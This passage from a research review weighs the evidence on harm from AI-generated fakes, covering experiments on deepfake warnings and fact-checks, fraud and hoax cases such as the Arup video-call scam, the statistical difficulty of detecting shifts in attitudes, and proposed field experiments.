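| Video with the confession drowned out by noise | 10.4% | Not tested |

The warning clearly worked, but about half of those who read it still relied on the video (53.3% in the first experiment). Some of these people may have doubted the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who accepted that the video was fake. Between 45% and 54% of this group still used it to conclude that the person was guilty.

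The set-up may exaggerate these results. Participants had to judge whether an invented official was guilty, knowing only what the experimenters had told them. Some may have treated the video as a clue in a story, assuming the experimenters would hardly show a confession if there were nothing in it. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. The groups were also small, with only 34 people watching the deepfake of the official after a specific warning. And the average warned viewer was far from certain, choosing an answer close to "maybe yes".

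A larger British study has since found much the same. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about an invented hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a local politician of being the driver. A warning reduced belief in the politician's guilt but did not eliminate it. The warning and a voiceover saying that the witness had fraud convictions together cut the video's effect by only about half.

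The warning said that the content was "likely to be false", which left some chance that it was true, so it was not unreasonable for participants to be slightly more suspicious of the politician. Clark and Lewandowsky also co-wrote this study, which again used a fictional crime. A stronger test would use a real event that participants already knew something about.

Fact-checks have had mixed results. In Dan's experiment, a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage to the politician and in some cases eliminated it. In Hameleers and colleagues' experiment, a fact-check made people believe the video even less but did not improve the politician's reputation. Full Fact's corrections may therefore change what people think happened without restoring their opinion of the person.

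Wrong warnings can also make people distrust real videos. Falsely labelling the real video of the official as a deepfake cut the share who relied on it from about 90% to 66%. The fall for the influencer was small enough to be chance. People and software are both bad at recognising AI video, so a platform that labelled millions of clips would mislabel some real ones.

### Consequences with a traceable cause

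Most of these experiments end with a questionnaire, and it is easier to say you would do something than to do it. Murphy and colleagues found that deepfakes reduced people's stated willingness to vote for one politician, Simon Harris, by up to 20%. Hedrih gives higher figures, 23% for the best video and 31% for the audio version. But nobody voted, and participants answered straight after seeing the fake, with no rebuttal from Harris and no election campaign under way.

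The clearest evidence that AI fakes change behaviour comes from individual cases. In early 2024 an employee of the British engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about HK$200 million, or £20 million, after a video call with deepfakes of senior colleagues. There is little doubt about the cause, because the employee could describe the call and the bank had records of the payments. Fact-checkers would never have come across this fake, because the criminals showed it to one person and did not post it. The scam adverts that use Keir Starmer's or Elon Musk's face are public, but each victim loses much less.

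A fake can also disrupt a public service. In December 2025, after a small earthquake in north-west England, a hoax picture on social media, probably made with AI, showed serious damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains for about an hour and a half while it checked the bridge, delaying 32 services.

Staff at Network Rail didn't have to believe the picture to have a good reason to stop the trains. Even a 5% chance that a railway bridge has collapsed is enough. Organisations responsible for safety will therefore often act on fakes they doubt, and getting better at recognising fakes would help them only if they could do it quickly and be almost certain.

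Misinformation also puts pressure on services in less dramatic ways. In *Misinformation and disinformation in London* (2026), a review by GLA City Intelligence for the Greater London Authority, interviewees reported harassment of staff and higher security costs, and said that organisations had taken down public information in response to threats. The interviewees were talking about misinformation of every kind, and the review does not show how much of it involved AI.

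A fake can harm the person it depicts even if no viewer does anything, and both the review and the harm-risk model include this kind of harm. Its cause is easy to establish because the victim can say what the fake did to them.

### Correlations that are harder to interpret

The London review also describes a possible consequence that is much harder to establish. Posts describing London as dangerous or lawless rose from under 900 in 2008 to more than 258,000 in 2024. London & Partners, which promotes the city abroad, says that more people overseas have been asking about safety. The posts may well have prompted those questions, but newspapers also report real crimes in London, and people would presumably ask about safety after reading those reports too. Nobody knows whether any investor or tourist stayed away.

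Health research has the same difficulty. Ching and colleagues cite work linking misinformation about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to a fall in childhood vaccination, but parents who refuse a vaccine may look for material that supports their decision. Experiments can avoid this problem by randomly choosing who sees the false claim. Ching and colleagues cite two such experiments on Covid-19. One found a small effect on what people intended to do, and the other found none. Both used false text, so they provide little evidence about the effect of a deepfake of a trusted doctor.

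False claims clearly played a part in the riots after the Southport attack, but it is unclear how much AI contributed, so the riots fall somewhere between the two kinds of evidence.

### Why fraud is easier to trace than attitudes

A single case of fraud is enough to prove that harm occurred. There is a payment with a date, an amount and a recipient, and it is fairly clear that the victim would not otherwise have made it, because hardly anyone sends money to a non-existent investment platform unless somebody has deceived them.

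Adding up the cases is harder. Victims may be too embarrassed to report what happened, and a bank that records an investment scam may not know whether a deepfake was involved. The deepfake may also be only the start of the scam, followed by weeks of phone calls from a persuasive salesman. Adding up all losses to scams that used deepfakes would therefore overstate how much the deepfakes themselves caused, and would leave out victims who didn't report their losses.

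Changes in social attitudes aren't recorded the way bank transactions are, so researchers have to compare groups of people, and detecting small changes requires very large groups. Suppose a fake moved support for a party from 50% to 51%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual standard of statistical significance, an experiment would need about 39,000 people who had seen the fake and another 39,000 who hadn't. A five-point change would need only about 1,600 in each group. The experiments on persuasion had between 443 and 5,724 participants, usually divided among several versions, so they could miss an effect large enough to decide a close election.

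CREST similarly distinguishes "acute" effects, which follow a particular event, from "chronic" ones, which build up through repetition and are especially hard to estimate. The harm-risk model's cumulative effects are chronic in this sense.

Full Fact and the University of Westminster found that two-thirds of the potential outcomes in their study concerned a large part or the whole of society. Some of those, such as riots, would be visible, but researchers might be unable to show whether political attitudes or support for climate policy had changed. Even if they followed up the items and found only scam victims, other harms might have occurred without leaving evidence.

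### What the results mean for the three views

The recognition tests support the view that AI fakes are a serious and growing harm. Viewers now fail to recognise more than half of the clips from some generators, and the experiments on warnings suggest that telling viewers a clip is fake solves only part of the problem, even if they are told before watching. The Arup fraud shows that a single convincing fake can cause a large financial loss.

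The evidence so far favours the sceptics on persuasion. Deepfakes had no consistent advantage over text or simple edits, and the Pelosi video changed people's opinions of Pelosi but not their politics. The main reason to doubt the sceptics' view is Dan's result. Another is the age of the fakes, since Barari and colleagues used material from 2020, and Hameleers and colleagues' fakes had visible glitches and relied on voice actors. Few experiments on belief have used the generators that did best in the recognition tests.

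Some evidence supports the view that the main damage is to trust in genuine information. A third of Murphy and colleagues' participants wrongly identified a true story as fake, and the false warnings made people doubt a real video of the official. But party loyalty can produce the same mistake. Barari and colleagues showed people genuine footage of Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Half of the Republicans accepted it as real, compared with 20% of the Democrats. Those Democrats may have used deepfakes as an excuse to dismiss the footage, but without deepfakes they would probably have found another excuse.

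### Experiments that could decide between them

The easiest improvement would be to repeat the comparison of video, edited footage and text using the best current generators. Researchers should test plausible claims about both famous and little-known people, and question participants again a month later.

A field experiment would be more convincing. A platform could recruit 200,000 willing users and divide them at random into three groups for six months. It would hide known AI fakes from the first group and an equal number of other false posts from the second, and leave the third group's feeds unchanged. Hiding posts avoids the ethical problem of showing people new lies, and each group would be large enough for researchers to detect a change of one percentage point.

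If AI fakes are unusually harmful, the first group should end up with fewer false beliefs and lose less money to scams than the second. If the sceptics are right, the two groups should have similar results. If the main damage is to trust, people who had seen fewer AI fakes should be more willing to believe genuine footage. The test of trust would be the weakest, because everyone in the experiment would still hear about deepfakes from friends and the news. The platform also couldn't hide fakes that nobody had recognised.

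Following up claims that raters have already judged harmful or harmless would test the harm-risk model more directly, but 112 items may be too few. If ten of the 46 rated potentially harmful led to documented harm, compared with two of the other 66, the difference would probably not be due to chance, but a difference of three to one easily could be. Documented harm is rare enough that the second result seems more likely. Full Fact could collect more cases by rating every claim when it publishes a check, whether or not AI was involved, and having outsiders look for consequences a year later. With more than 600 checks a year, it would soon have enough, including the ordinary false claims that the first study left out.
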